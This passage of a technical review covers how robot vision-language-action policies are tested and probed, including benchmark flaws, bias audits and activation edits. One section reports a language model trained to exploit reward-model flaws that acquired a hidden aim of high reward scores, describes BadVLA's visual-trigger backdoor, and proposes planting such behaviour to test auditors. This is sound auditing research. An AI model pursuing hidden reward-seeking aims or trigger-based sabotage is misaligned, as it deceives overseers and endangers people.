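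Some failures on LIBERO-PRO are caused by the benchmark rather than the robot. Singh and Kanjilal found that its software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. A test program that uses this instruction gives the policy the old task but scores it on the new goal, so a policy that followed the instruction perfectly would fail. It is unclear which published scores are affected. In a separate re-evaluation with the correct instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 26% of rollouts on new tasks, not 1%. Tang and colleagues took their figure for π0.5 from Zhou and colleagues, so their model's lead on new tasks may be smaller than it looks. Other test cases are impossible for any policy. When the object is moved 35 centimetres in one direction, it starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks.

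### Why newer policies do better

To train RageVLA, Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 demonstrations with the objects in random places, so that an object's identity no longer predicted its position. This fixed the weakness they had targeted, but they did not vary colours or textures. With restyled objects, RageVLA succeeds in only 45% of attempts on LIBERO's longest tasks, against 92% for π0.5.

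Tang and colleagues used no demonstrations, so their model had no recorded movements to copy. They rewarded it whenever the simulator reported success. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45% across the position and task tests, compared with 11% for π0.5. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model wrote a program for each task and repaired it after practice runs. These programs succeeded in 98% of trials on LIBERO-PRO's ten grocery tasks with positions changed.

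### Cameras, light and changes during a run

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took a different set of conditions and varied them over 10,030 test cases. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, changed the lighting or background, blurred the images, rewrote the instructions, and added or shifted objects. Here are some of their results for policies of that time:

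| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 60% | 37% | 86% | 92% |
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 80% | 79% |
| UniVLA | 95% | 4% | 50% | 59% | 80% |

Several policies resist changes in lighting partly because they also use a camera on the arm's wrist, whose view stays much the same whatever the room looks like. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three such policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero.

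Newer policies handle these changes better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for its own policy, about two points above π0.5. But *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds changes that happen while the robot is working, such as someone moving the basket after the arm has set off. Across 17 policies, changes during a run lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. LingBot-VA, which predicts future images before it chooses a movement, did best, but its success rate still fell from 98.5% to 81.8%. It succeeded in 57% of runs when the destination moved beforehand and 29% when the destination moved during the run.

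A success rate also doesn't show how the robot did the task. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) measured how far a policy pushed objects that it had no reason to touch. Cosmos Policy and π0.5 both succeeded in more than 96% of rollouts, but π0.5 pushed those objects about 40 times as far. This should also be measured if the robot will work near fragile objects such as wine glasses.

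### Looking for unwanted associations

Data from the web can give a robot unwanted associations. An ordinary benchmark won't reveal them if none of its tasks brings them out, so auditors have to write commands designed to do so. In the best-known early audit, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested an existing robot system that used CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions to judge how well a picture matches a description.

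The robot had to sort blocks with photographs of faces, following commands such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". Nothing in a face shows that someone is a criminal, so the right response was to leave the blocks alone. In the trial that Hundt and colleagues illustrate, the robot chose the block with a Black man's face first, then one with a white man's. According to Johns Hopkins University's summary, the robot picked Black men as "criminals" 10% more often than white men. It also picked women less often than men when told to find a doctor.

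Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, applied the idea to language models that choose a robot's actions. They wrote 16 prompts for jobs such as rescue, security patrol and carrying luggage. In one, a factory robot must decide whether its trust in a person is low, medium or high. They inserted descriptions of people by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, and recorded the probability p(l | i) that the model gave each option l after prompt i. When the robot had to choose between two people, they ran the prompt with the names in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour whoever comes first.

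The models rated "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. Every model also failed separate safety tests. Among other things, models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids.

These experiments measured text rather than a robot's movements, so they show what a robot might do if its software passed such descriptions to the model and carried out the answer. The models are also at least two years old, and neither study tested a VLA. An auditor could fairly easily repeat the test on a current VLA by putting two photographs on a table, telling the robot to hand the cup to the doctor, then swapping the photographs and giving the same instruction again. The harder problem is that auditors find only the associations they have thought to test.

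### What a clean record proves

If a robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure, a programmer can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A robot that fails 1% of the time would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing all 300, and one that fails more often would have a smaller chance. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

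Stricter limits require many more trials. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, one arm would take almost six weeks, working day and night. If the robot fails and engineers retrain it, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested different weights.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a programmer runs 30 trials with the can in each of ten places, and success depends almost entirely on the place, the 300 trials provide little more information than ten. The limit for ten trials without a failure is 26%.

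Even a large and careful test covers only situations like those in it. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 rollouts on LIBERO's grocery tasks, which would put its failure rate below 0.6% by the same formula. It failed 16.6% of the time on 2,518 altered versions of those tasks from LIBERO-Plus. The 0.6% limit applied only to the unaltered tasks, so the two results are consistent.

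### Testing the auditors

When auditors search for bad behaviour and find none, the result means little unless their method would have found it if it were there. One way to check is to plant a behaviour and see whether people who don't know about it can find it. This follows the microprocessor study's advice to try methods first on a system that people already understand.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set out to give a language model a hidden aim. Language models are often trained using scores from a second model, called a reward model, which has flaws. The researchers taught their model about a list of supposed flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired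 a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. One failure is weak evidence that behavioural testing is not enough, particularly since the successful teams also used it alongside other methods.

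Robotics seems to have no equivalent contest yet. The closest work comes from security research. *BadVLA* (2025) presents a way to train a VLA to work normally until a chosen visual trigger appears, and then fail. A robot trained this way would pass ordinary tests. However, the purpose was to demonstrate an attack, not to measure how well auditors find one.

The workshop could run its own small contest. One programmer would add demonstrations in which the arm drops the can behind the basket whenever a red mug is in view, then hand the robot to colleagues along with several unaltered ones. Without the unaltered robots, an auditor could find every planted behaviour simply by suspecting every robot. Even if the colleagues found ten out of ten, by the formula for clean records they could still miss up to 26% of such behaviours. They might also do worse with behaviours that arise by accident,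 which could be less distinctive than a reaction to a red mug.

### Is testing enough?

There is a good case that testing behaviour is enough for many robots. Tests exposed the failures on LIBERO without anyone having to understand the models' weights, and some of the remedies didn't require that understanding either. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more varied demonstrations, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 56% to 93%. A factory can also restrict what its robot encounters. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe everywhere, developers might instead validate robots for particular operating conditions. An arm that always sorts the same parts under the same lamps may never need any inspection beyond such tests.

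The usual reply is that nobody can test every physical situation. LIBERO-Plus covers seven kinds of change. With just ten settings for each, there would be ten million combinations, and one arm running one-minute trials nonstop would need 19 years to try each of them once. Simulation is faster, but programmers then also have to know that the simulator matches the real world.

Programmers also can't safely infer the effect of combined changes from tests of each change alone. Suppose a policy keeps 80% of its successes when the camera moves and 80% when the light changes. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 64% when both happened. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that it consistently succeeded less often than it would have if the effects were independent.

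This reply is only partly right, because the limit of 3/n does not depend on how many situations are possible. If 300 situations were drawn at random from a robot's future work, they would give the same 1% limit whether there were a thousand possibilities or ten trillion. But such a sample is hard to draw. A factory manager can come close, because next month's parts will look like this month's. The maker of a household robot cannot sample kitchens people have not yet furnished or commands they have not yet thought of.

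The severity of a failure also matters. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable when a robot picks up cans, but not when it lifts people out of bed. Showing by tests alone that such a robot drops someone less than once in a million lifts would take about three million trials without a drop. Its makers would need other grounds for confidence, such as mechanical limits on what the arm can do, or knowledge of what its movements depend on.

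## Can a programmer check whether the robot represents a given fact?

Programmers who have a robot's weights can do more than test its behaviour. They can record its activations while it works and try to recover a particular fact from them, such as the gripper's position. They usually do this by training a simple model, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activations.

### How a probe works

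Suppose the workshop's programmers want to know whether their arm's network encodes the height of the gripper. They run the arm and, at many moments, record one layer's activations and the true height, which they can calculate from the joint angles. They then look for the weighted sum of the activations that best matches the true heights. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which applies this method to π0.5, writes the probe as φ(z) = wᵀz + b, where z is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe doesn't change the robot's own weights.

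A layer with two activations is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Activations (z₁, z₂) | True height |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 cm |
| (3, 2) | 14 cm |
| (3, 6) | 10 cm |

When z₁ rises by 2 and z₂ stays the same, the gripper is 4 centimetres higher, so z₁ gets a weight of 2. When z₂ rises by 4 and z₁ stays the same, the gripper is 4 centimetres lower, so z₂ gets a weight of −1. Adding a constant of 10 makes the results match the gripper's heights, so the probe is 2z₁ − z₂ + 10.

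A probe with three adjustable numbers would have fitted these three moments perfectly even if the programmers had made up the heights, so the fit is not yet evidence that the robot represents height. The programmers therefore test the probe on scenes that were not used to fit it. Suppose the activations in those scenes are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 3). The probe predicts heights of 9, 12 and 15 centimetres, and the true heights are 8, 12 and 16. Researchers usually summarise such results as R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences between the true values and their average. Here it is 1 − 2/32, or about 0.94. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the average height.

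The fact also has to vary. In the workshop's 200 demonstrations the basket always stands at 60 centimetres, so a probe that outputs "60" every time, without using the activations, is always right. To find out whether the network encodes the basket's position, the programmers have to make recordings with the basket in different positions.

### Has the probe learned the fact itself?

A layer of a real VLA has thousands of activations, so a probe could learn to compute a fact from them that the VLA itself doesn't represent. Similarly, a large enough probe attached directly to the camera's pixels could learn to find the basket, but that wouldn't show that the camera represents the basket's location.

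Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

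| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes label parts of speech about equally well. But the small neural network does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the labels as well as on the representations it is given. Selectivity is still a standard check, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

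In a robot, the most likely shortcut for a probe is elapsed time. If the arm always touches the can about four seconds into the task, a probe for contact could do well by tracking how long the task has been running. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a probe might rely on how far along a chain of reasoning an activation comes from. One of its control probes is trained to predict a random label for each position in the chain, which it can do only by recovering the position. Robot programmers could likewise give each second of the task a random label and measure how well a probe learns the labels.

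### Recoverable by what, and how accurately?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that in information theory, learning a task is the same as finding the information for it. They recommended always using the most accurate probe available, but they also pointed out that a language model's activations cannot contain more information about a sentence than the sentence does, because processing can lose information but never add any. Similarly, a robot's activations contain no more information about the basket than the camera images and other inputs do. If programmers allow any probe, however powerful, they mostly find out what is in the images. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need a proper definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

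*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), published in October, gives a definition for VLAs that takes this into account. Let a be the activations and z the true value of some quantity, such as the gripper's height. Let V be a class of allowed readouts, which are formulas γ that turn activations into an estimate of z, and let d measure the error of the estimate. The quantity is recoverable relative to V, with tolerance ε, if

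inf over γ in V of E[d(γ(a), z)] ≤ ε.

In other words, the best allowed readout must have an average error of at most ε. The probe in the example above was off by 1, 0 and 1 centimetres, an average of 0.67. If those moments are typical, a linear readout can recover the gripper's height to within 1 centimetre. It can be recovered to within half a centimetre only if some other linear readout has an average error of at most 0.5 centimetres.

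The answer can also depend on the kind of readout the programmer uses. Suppose a layer's two activations are (0, 0) or (1, 1) when the gripper is holding a can, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) when it is empty. No weighted sum separates these cases, because raising one activation from 0 to 1 changes "holding" to "empty" when the other is 0, and "empty" to "holding" when the other is 1. The formula (z₁ − z₂)² does separate them, giving 0 for holding and 1 for empty. A programmer who tried only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the layer had no information about whether the gripper was holding the can. A failed probe rules out only one kind of readout on one layer, so the information may still be there in another form.

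Most researchers nevertheless start with linear probes, which have little capacity to work out a fact for themselves.

### Objects, actions and upcoming changes in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tested whether OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, represents simple facts. They ran it on ten simulated tasks that involved picking up a black bowl and putting it on a plate, and kept five successful rollouts of each. At every moment, they used the simulator to label whether each of 224 facts about objects was true, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and did the same for 12 facts about actions, such as whether the gripper was holding the bowl. They fitted one probe for objects and one for actions to each of the model's 33 layers, and held out whole rollouts for testing.

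Accuracy was above 90% in most layers, but much lower in the layer where the activations enter the language model. Lu and colleagues had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern. They suspect the task was too easy. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always moved a bowl to the plate.

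The accuracy figures also need a baseline. Lu and colleagues dropped facts that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, but did not balance true and false cases for the rest. If a fact is true 5% of the time, a probe that always outputs "false" is 95% accurate. The results make it likely that OpenVLA encodes some of these facts, but do not show how many.

Lu and colleagues also connected the probes to DIARC, a rule-based system that reasons with explicit statements. DIARC could, for example, detect a contradiction if the probes indicated that a bowl was both on the plate and in a drawer. This would be a useful warning, but it could mean either that the robot's representation was inconsistent or that a probe was wrong.

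Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) ran a more ambitious test in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*. They checked whether OpenVLA's activations predict how the scene is about to change. The model first turns each camera image into lists of numbers called embeddings. The researchers averaged these over the image and trained probes to predict how that average would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Depending on the set of tasks, the best probes reached an R² of only 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead, and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead. Longer intervals are easier because the change over a single step is mostly noise.

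Since a probe might learn to predict the change by itself, the researchers also trained probes on the current embeddings alone. Probes with access to the deeper activations did better in every comparison. This advantage was small for an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, so the model seems to have acquired the information during training.

Molinari and colleagues describe this as a world model, but a simpler explanation is that the probes are picking up the movement OpenVLA is about to choose, which its activations presumably contain. Anyone who knows that the arm is about to move left can predict a good deal about the next image. A world model should also predict what would happen if the arm moved right instead, which these probes did not test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) allows for such a test by defining probes for VLAs so that the readout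 can depend on the planned actions.

### Position, distance and contact in MolmoBot

The October study that supplied the definition also contains the most careful probing of a robot model so far. Its main subject is MolmoBot, an open VLA trained in simulation. MolmoBot's backbone receives the instruction and images from two cameras. Only the action expert receives joint readings, so the backbone has to infer the gripper's position from the images. The backbone and action expert each have 36 layers. In the simulator, the researchers could move objects and the arm instantly, a technique they call teleporting. They tested every probe on houses not used to fit it.

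The test for position used 945 scenes, each with five placements of the target object combined with ten poses of the arm, so the gripper's position revealed almost nothing about the target's. Linear probes on the backbone recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 and the target's with 0.75, and the typical error along each axis was smaller than the width of the gripper. Each position took up exactly three dimensions of the activations. When the gripper moved in a straight line in the room, the activations also moved along a nearly straight line.

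Part of the target's score came from recognising the scene, since tables differ in height from house to house. After the researchers subtracted each scene's average, the gripper's score stayed at 0.92 but the target's fell to 0.57. A programmer who wants to track an object within one kitchen should expect a score closer to 0.57.

Whether MolmoBot appears to encode the other objects on the table depends on the readout used to check. A single linear readout for the position of any visible object failed to track the target when the target moved within a scene, although one fitted to the target alone succeeded on the fixed camera's view. But a readout applied separately to each small patch of the image detected fairly well whether that patch showed an object the instruction had not named. So the backbone seems to contain information about other objects in the image, but no map of where they are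 on the table.

MolmoBot encodes distance to the target in two ways, one for distances under 15 centimetres and one for longer distances. To show this, the researchers found the direction in activation space that best predicted long distances, removed it from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left and repeated this up to 32 times. The R² for long distances fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while for short ones it was still 0.71. When they erased the short-distance code instead, the R² fell much more for short distances than for long ones.

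The researchers also compared the two probes' weights using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.04. Because of noise, even copies of the same probe fitted to different halves of the data reached only about 0.23, so 0.04 should be compared with that figure rather than with 1. When the researchers made artificial activations that stored distance along one direction, the same procedure gave 0.95, which indicates that the method does not create two codes where there is only one. They suggest that a single direction may not be precise enough for both long movements across the table and the final approach to a handle.

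A probe detected with 91.3% accuracy whether the gripper was touching the target, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer. Contact normally happens at a predictable point in the task, so the probe might only have been tracking the robot's progress. To rule this out, the researchers stopped the arm and either teleported the object into the gripper too early or pulled it out of the gripper. The probe's training data included no such cases, but it still detected contact well above chance, which timing alone cannot explain.

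### A paused arm

The same kind of test gave a different result for the phase of the task. A probe on MolmoBot's action expert distinguished between reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Its accuracy averaged 92% over the four phases, compared with 25% for guessing. A programmer who saw only this figure might conclude that the robot keeps track of its progress through the task.

MolmoBot normally receives two images from each camera, the current one and one from eight steps earlier. The researchers gave it the current image twice, so the arm appeared to have stopped. During reaching, the probe's output shifted towards grasping, and the share of planned steps that closed the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. During placing, that share fell by 68 points, so the robot tended to let go.

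The likely reason is that in the demonstrations the arm pauses when the gripper opens or closes. MolmoBot has no record of its previous actions and has to infer the phase from what it sees, so it treats a pause as a sign to use the gripper. If something else, such as a software delay, stops the arm halfway to a can, the robot may close its gripper on nothing.

The researchers repeated some of the probing on π0.5 and another model, MolmoAct2, using recordings of real robots. In all three models, they recovered the gripper's position with an R² between 0.78 and 0.92 and found the two codes for distance. They could not repeat the teleporting because they could not move objects in a recording.

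### Changing the encoded wrist angle

To find out whether MolmoBot uses what it encodes, the researchers changed its activations and looked at how its movements changed.

They began with the angle of the wrist joint, which turns from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees. As it turns, the activations in the action expert trace an open arc. The arc changes direction along the way, so adding the same numbers to the activations cannot represent "20 degrees further" at every angle. The study illustrates the general point with a helix, whose points are (t, cos t, sin t). Anyone can read t from the first number, but changing only that number gives a point off the helix. To stay close to activations that the robot's network might produce, the researchers trained a small network to translate activations into points on a circle. They rotated the point, translated it back and added the difference to the robot's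 activations.

The wrist turned in the opposite direction to the edit. If the encoded angle were a command, the wrist would have turned in the same direction. For each degree the researchers added, the next planned movement rotated the wrist about a third of a degree the other way. When they reapplied the edit every time the robot planned a movement, the wrist ended up turned in the opposite direction by 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the edit.

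This is what a robot would do if it had a false belief about its wrist. Suppose the wrist is at 0 degrees, where the task needs it, and an edit adds 20 degrees to the encoded angle. The robot turns the wrist back until the encoded angle reads 0, which leaves the real wrist at −20. Similarly, a warm cup next to a thermostat makes a room colder because the thermostat registers a higher temperature than the room's.

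The gripper code works differently. The researchers started from the output they wanted, such as a command to close, and calculated what to add to the action expert's activations to produce it without moving the arm's joints. These edits changed the gripper command directly, with no sign of compensation.

The two experiments differ, however, in how the researchers chose the edits. They built the wrist edit from the robot's encoding of the angle, without specifying any movement. They selected the gripper edits for changing the command, so that change was expected. The edits' simple common structure is the informative result. A single direction accounted for about 70% of the variation among them, and near the end of the action expert they pointed from the activations for an open gripper towards those for a closed one. Edits restricted to that direction also disturbed the arm's joints, so the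 gripper code is not completely separate. The researchers measured the planned gripper commands but did not have the robot carry them out.

### When information counts as representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the first criterion is met. The wrist experiment provides evidence for all three. The encoded angle matches the real one in normal operation, changing the encoded angle changes the movement, and when the encoded angle is wrong, the robot moves as if that angle were correct.

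*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, in reply to Harding, that the possibility of error doesn't matter. Its example is a map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so being right or wrong does not by itself explain success or failure. The test on this view is whether the state plays a causal role in a range of behaviour related to the feature. A map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses it for anything that concerns ink.

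The wrist code is a good candidate for a representation on either view, though the evidence comes from one model and fewer than ten scenes. It also meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a system must use a representation for it to count as a belief. That isn't enough to call it a belief in any richer sense, because a thermostat also compensates for changes.

The gripper code is harder to classify. Setting it to "closed" makes the robot close the gripper, so the code plays a clear causal role but cannot easily be wrong about the gripper. It is more like an order than a report. Both codes are easy to read, so probe accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

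Other information in the robot may be readable without affecting what the robot does. In MolmoBot's backbone, a probe could read the coming gripper command with an R² of up to 0.86, but by layer 28, the researchers' edits changed the command no more often than a control edit did. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that a robot can even fail to act on the object named in an instruction when that object is readable from its internal state.

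### Facts nobody thought to ask about

A programmer has to choose a fact before fitting a probe to it. The MolmoBot researchers chose seven quantities that matter for picking things up, and they acknowledge that their catalogue depends on labels supplied in advance. Lu and colleagues' 236 facts came from a list of relations that their software could check. If a robot had learned to drop cans whenever a red mug was in view, neither set of probes would have revealed it. The programmers would need to suspect the mug, record scenes with and without it, and fit a new probe.

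Even then, the programmers would learn only that the network represents the mug. The rule that links the mug to dropping the can is stored in the weights. A probe reads activations, so it can detect the rule only while the rule is affecting them, in a scene that someone thought to set up.

Researchers have also looked for structure without choosing a fact first. An early attempt, *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection* (Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues, 2020), trained a network to compress the activations of a small pick-and-place policy, then plotted the results and coloured them by what the robot was doing. Activations for approaching merged into those for grasping, and those for grasping into those for pulling back, without forming clear groups. The plot would have been hard to interpret without the colours. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns,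 can find many more candidates, but someone still has to work out what each pattern means.

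## Does the robot act on the information it holds?

Probes can show that a robot's activations contain a fact. To find out whether the robot acts on that fact, programmers have to change the instruction, or change the activations directly, and see whether the robot's movements change too.

### Naming a different object

*Encoded but Not in Control* describes a test that changes one object's name in the instruction and leaves the scene unchanged. The researchers used policies fine-tuned on the LIBERO benchmark and ten of its simulated scenes, each with a basket and six groceries. Each scene has one standard task, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and the researchers replaced "ketchup" with "milk" or another item on the table. Every item was visible, within reach and present in the training data. The researchers repeated the test with two of the policies in six real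 scenes.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the named object | Went for the old object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

GR00T N1.7 is an open VLA from Nvidia. FastWAM, like LingBot-VA, learned to predict future images as well as movements. With the usual instructions, all four policies succeeded in more than 98% of rollouts on the simulated tasks. With the new instructions, they did worse than picking one of the six objects at random, which would select the named object about 17% of the time.

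The researchers then fitted linear probes to π0.5 and GR00T, and these identified the newly named object with almost perfect accuracy. But the probes read the activations at the words of the instruction, which included "milk". Since the rest of the instruction never changed, the probes needed only some trace of that word to identify the object. Their accuracy therefore shows that the network retained the name, but not that it had connected the name to the carton on the table.

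An analysis of attention gives some idea of where the connection fails. Attention is how a transformer's activations for one item draw on those for others. To measure the contribution of each word and image patch, the researchers added up everything that attention passed from it to the part of the network that computes movements, then took the size of the total. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and about 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. In GR00T, it ranged from about 12% to 23%. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

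These shares do not explain the failure by themselves. One word can determine which object to pick up, so a small contribution from the instruction could still be decisive. The instruction also contributed far more to π0.5 on LIBERO than on the real robot, yet the policy followed the new name about equally rarely in both settings. The researchers say they have not shown a causal link.

### When the wording matters

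The same policies do react to language. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, like "Find the rusty clock and bring it to the river", π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 65% on the grocery tasks and from 98% to 12% on LIBERO-Goal.

The difference between these two sets of tasks is informative. Each grocery task has its own arrangement of objects, so a policy can tell from the camera images what to do. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, and only the instruction says which of them the robot should carry out. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found the same pattern when they gave policies no instruction at all:

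| Policy | Grocery tasks: correct instruction | Grocery tasks: none | Shared scene: correct instruction | Shared scene: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |

A policy that succeeds in 93% of rollouts in a shared scene must be using the instruction to choose between tasks, but it may not understand the sentence. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts. In the instruction-swap study, π0.5 still succeeded 82% of the time in LIBERO-Goal when random nouns replaced the names of objects. The policy may be treating the sentence as a label that it can recognise from the remaining words.

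SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million weights, differed from OpenVLA-OFT in needing an instruction even when the scene already indicated the task. It completed 89% of the grocery tasks with the right instruction but none of 500 with an empty one.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for effects too small to change whether a task succeeds. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways, using synonyms, more general words, reversed directions such as "right" for "left", names of objects not in the scene, and an empty string. They then ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with each altered instruction, put back the original activations at one layer, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that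 affects the movement.

Both models' behavior changed a lot when the instruction was empty or its directions were reversed, but little when it named an absent object. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. This fits the swap results, where the object's name mostly did not affect what the robots did.

The findings about individual layers are less reliable for π0.5 than for GR00T. To save computation, Wulff and Cangelosi mostly estimated each layer's effect from gradients, and checked a sample by replacing the activations. The results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

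The study also compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never let the robot move. If changing "left" to "right" in the instruction changes the predicted movement, the word has had an effect, but the arm might still not go to the plate on the right.

### Injecting activations from another task

To find out what the activations make the robot do, Grant and colleagues replaced them wholesale. They recorded a policy's activations during a successful rollout of one task, A. They then started another task, B, with B's scene and instruction, and overwrote the activations as the robot worked. With H for the activations, t for the time step and ℓ for the layer, the operation is

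H_B(t, ℓ) ← H_A(t, ℓ).

The rest of the network runs as usual. In π0.5, the researchers injected into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0).

They scored each rollout by whether its movements were closer in direction to those of task A or task B, using the cosine of the angle between movements. They left out near-ties, in which the two cosines differed by 0.05 or less. By this measure, π0.5 followed the injected task in 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts. It completed the task it was supposed to do in only 2.6%.

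| Policy | Followed the injected task, near-ties left out | Near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Including near-ties makes no difference for π0.5, but it removes most of the effect for X-VLA, where 60% of the steps were too close to call. GR00T's two figures are not directly comparable, because the lower one is based on the gripper's velocity rather than the full movement command. SmolVLA's lower rate may partly reflect a weaker intervention, because the way its software runs the layers let the researchers replace only part of what each layer passes on. The rest of the live activations still went through.

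Any large disturbance might have disrupted task B, so Grant and colleagues also injected random activations of the same overall size into π0.5. The robot's movements were closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 rollouts, about the rate expected by chance. The effect therefore depends on the content of the recorded activations.

However, the scoring is lenient, so a high rate does not prove that the arm retraced the original path. In a smaller test, the rate fell only from 100% to 87% when the researchers injected the recorded steps in shuffled order. A separate comparison of path shapes also favoured task A in 294 of 338 rollouts.

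### Trials on a real arm

Grant and colleagues next fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks with a UR10e, an industrial arm. They recorded the model's activations while the arm put a plush toy in a bowl and while it stacked a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the stacking activations after asking for the toy task, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they injected the toy activations after asking for stacking, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it and then did something else. Without injection, the arm did the wrong task in none of 49 trials, and with random activations injected, it did so in one of 48.

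Then the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there. When the researchers had swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace. In their view, the scene determines which stored movement the action expert carries out. This would explain why the policies fail on benchmarks that move objects.

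### What a replayed recording can show

The injection experiments support less than this because they overwrote the activations at layer 17, the last layer of π0.5's action expert. After that, nothing the network has computed from the current camera images can reach the output through the earlier layers.

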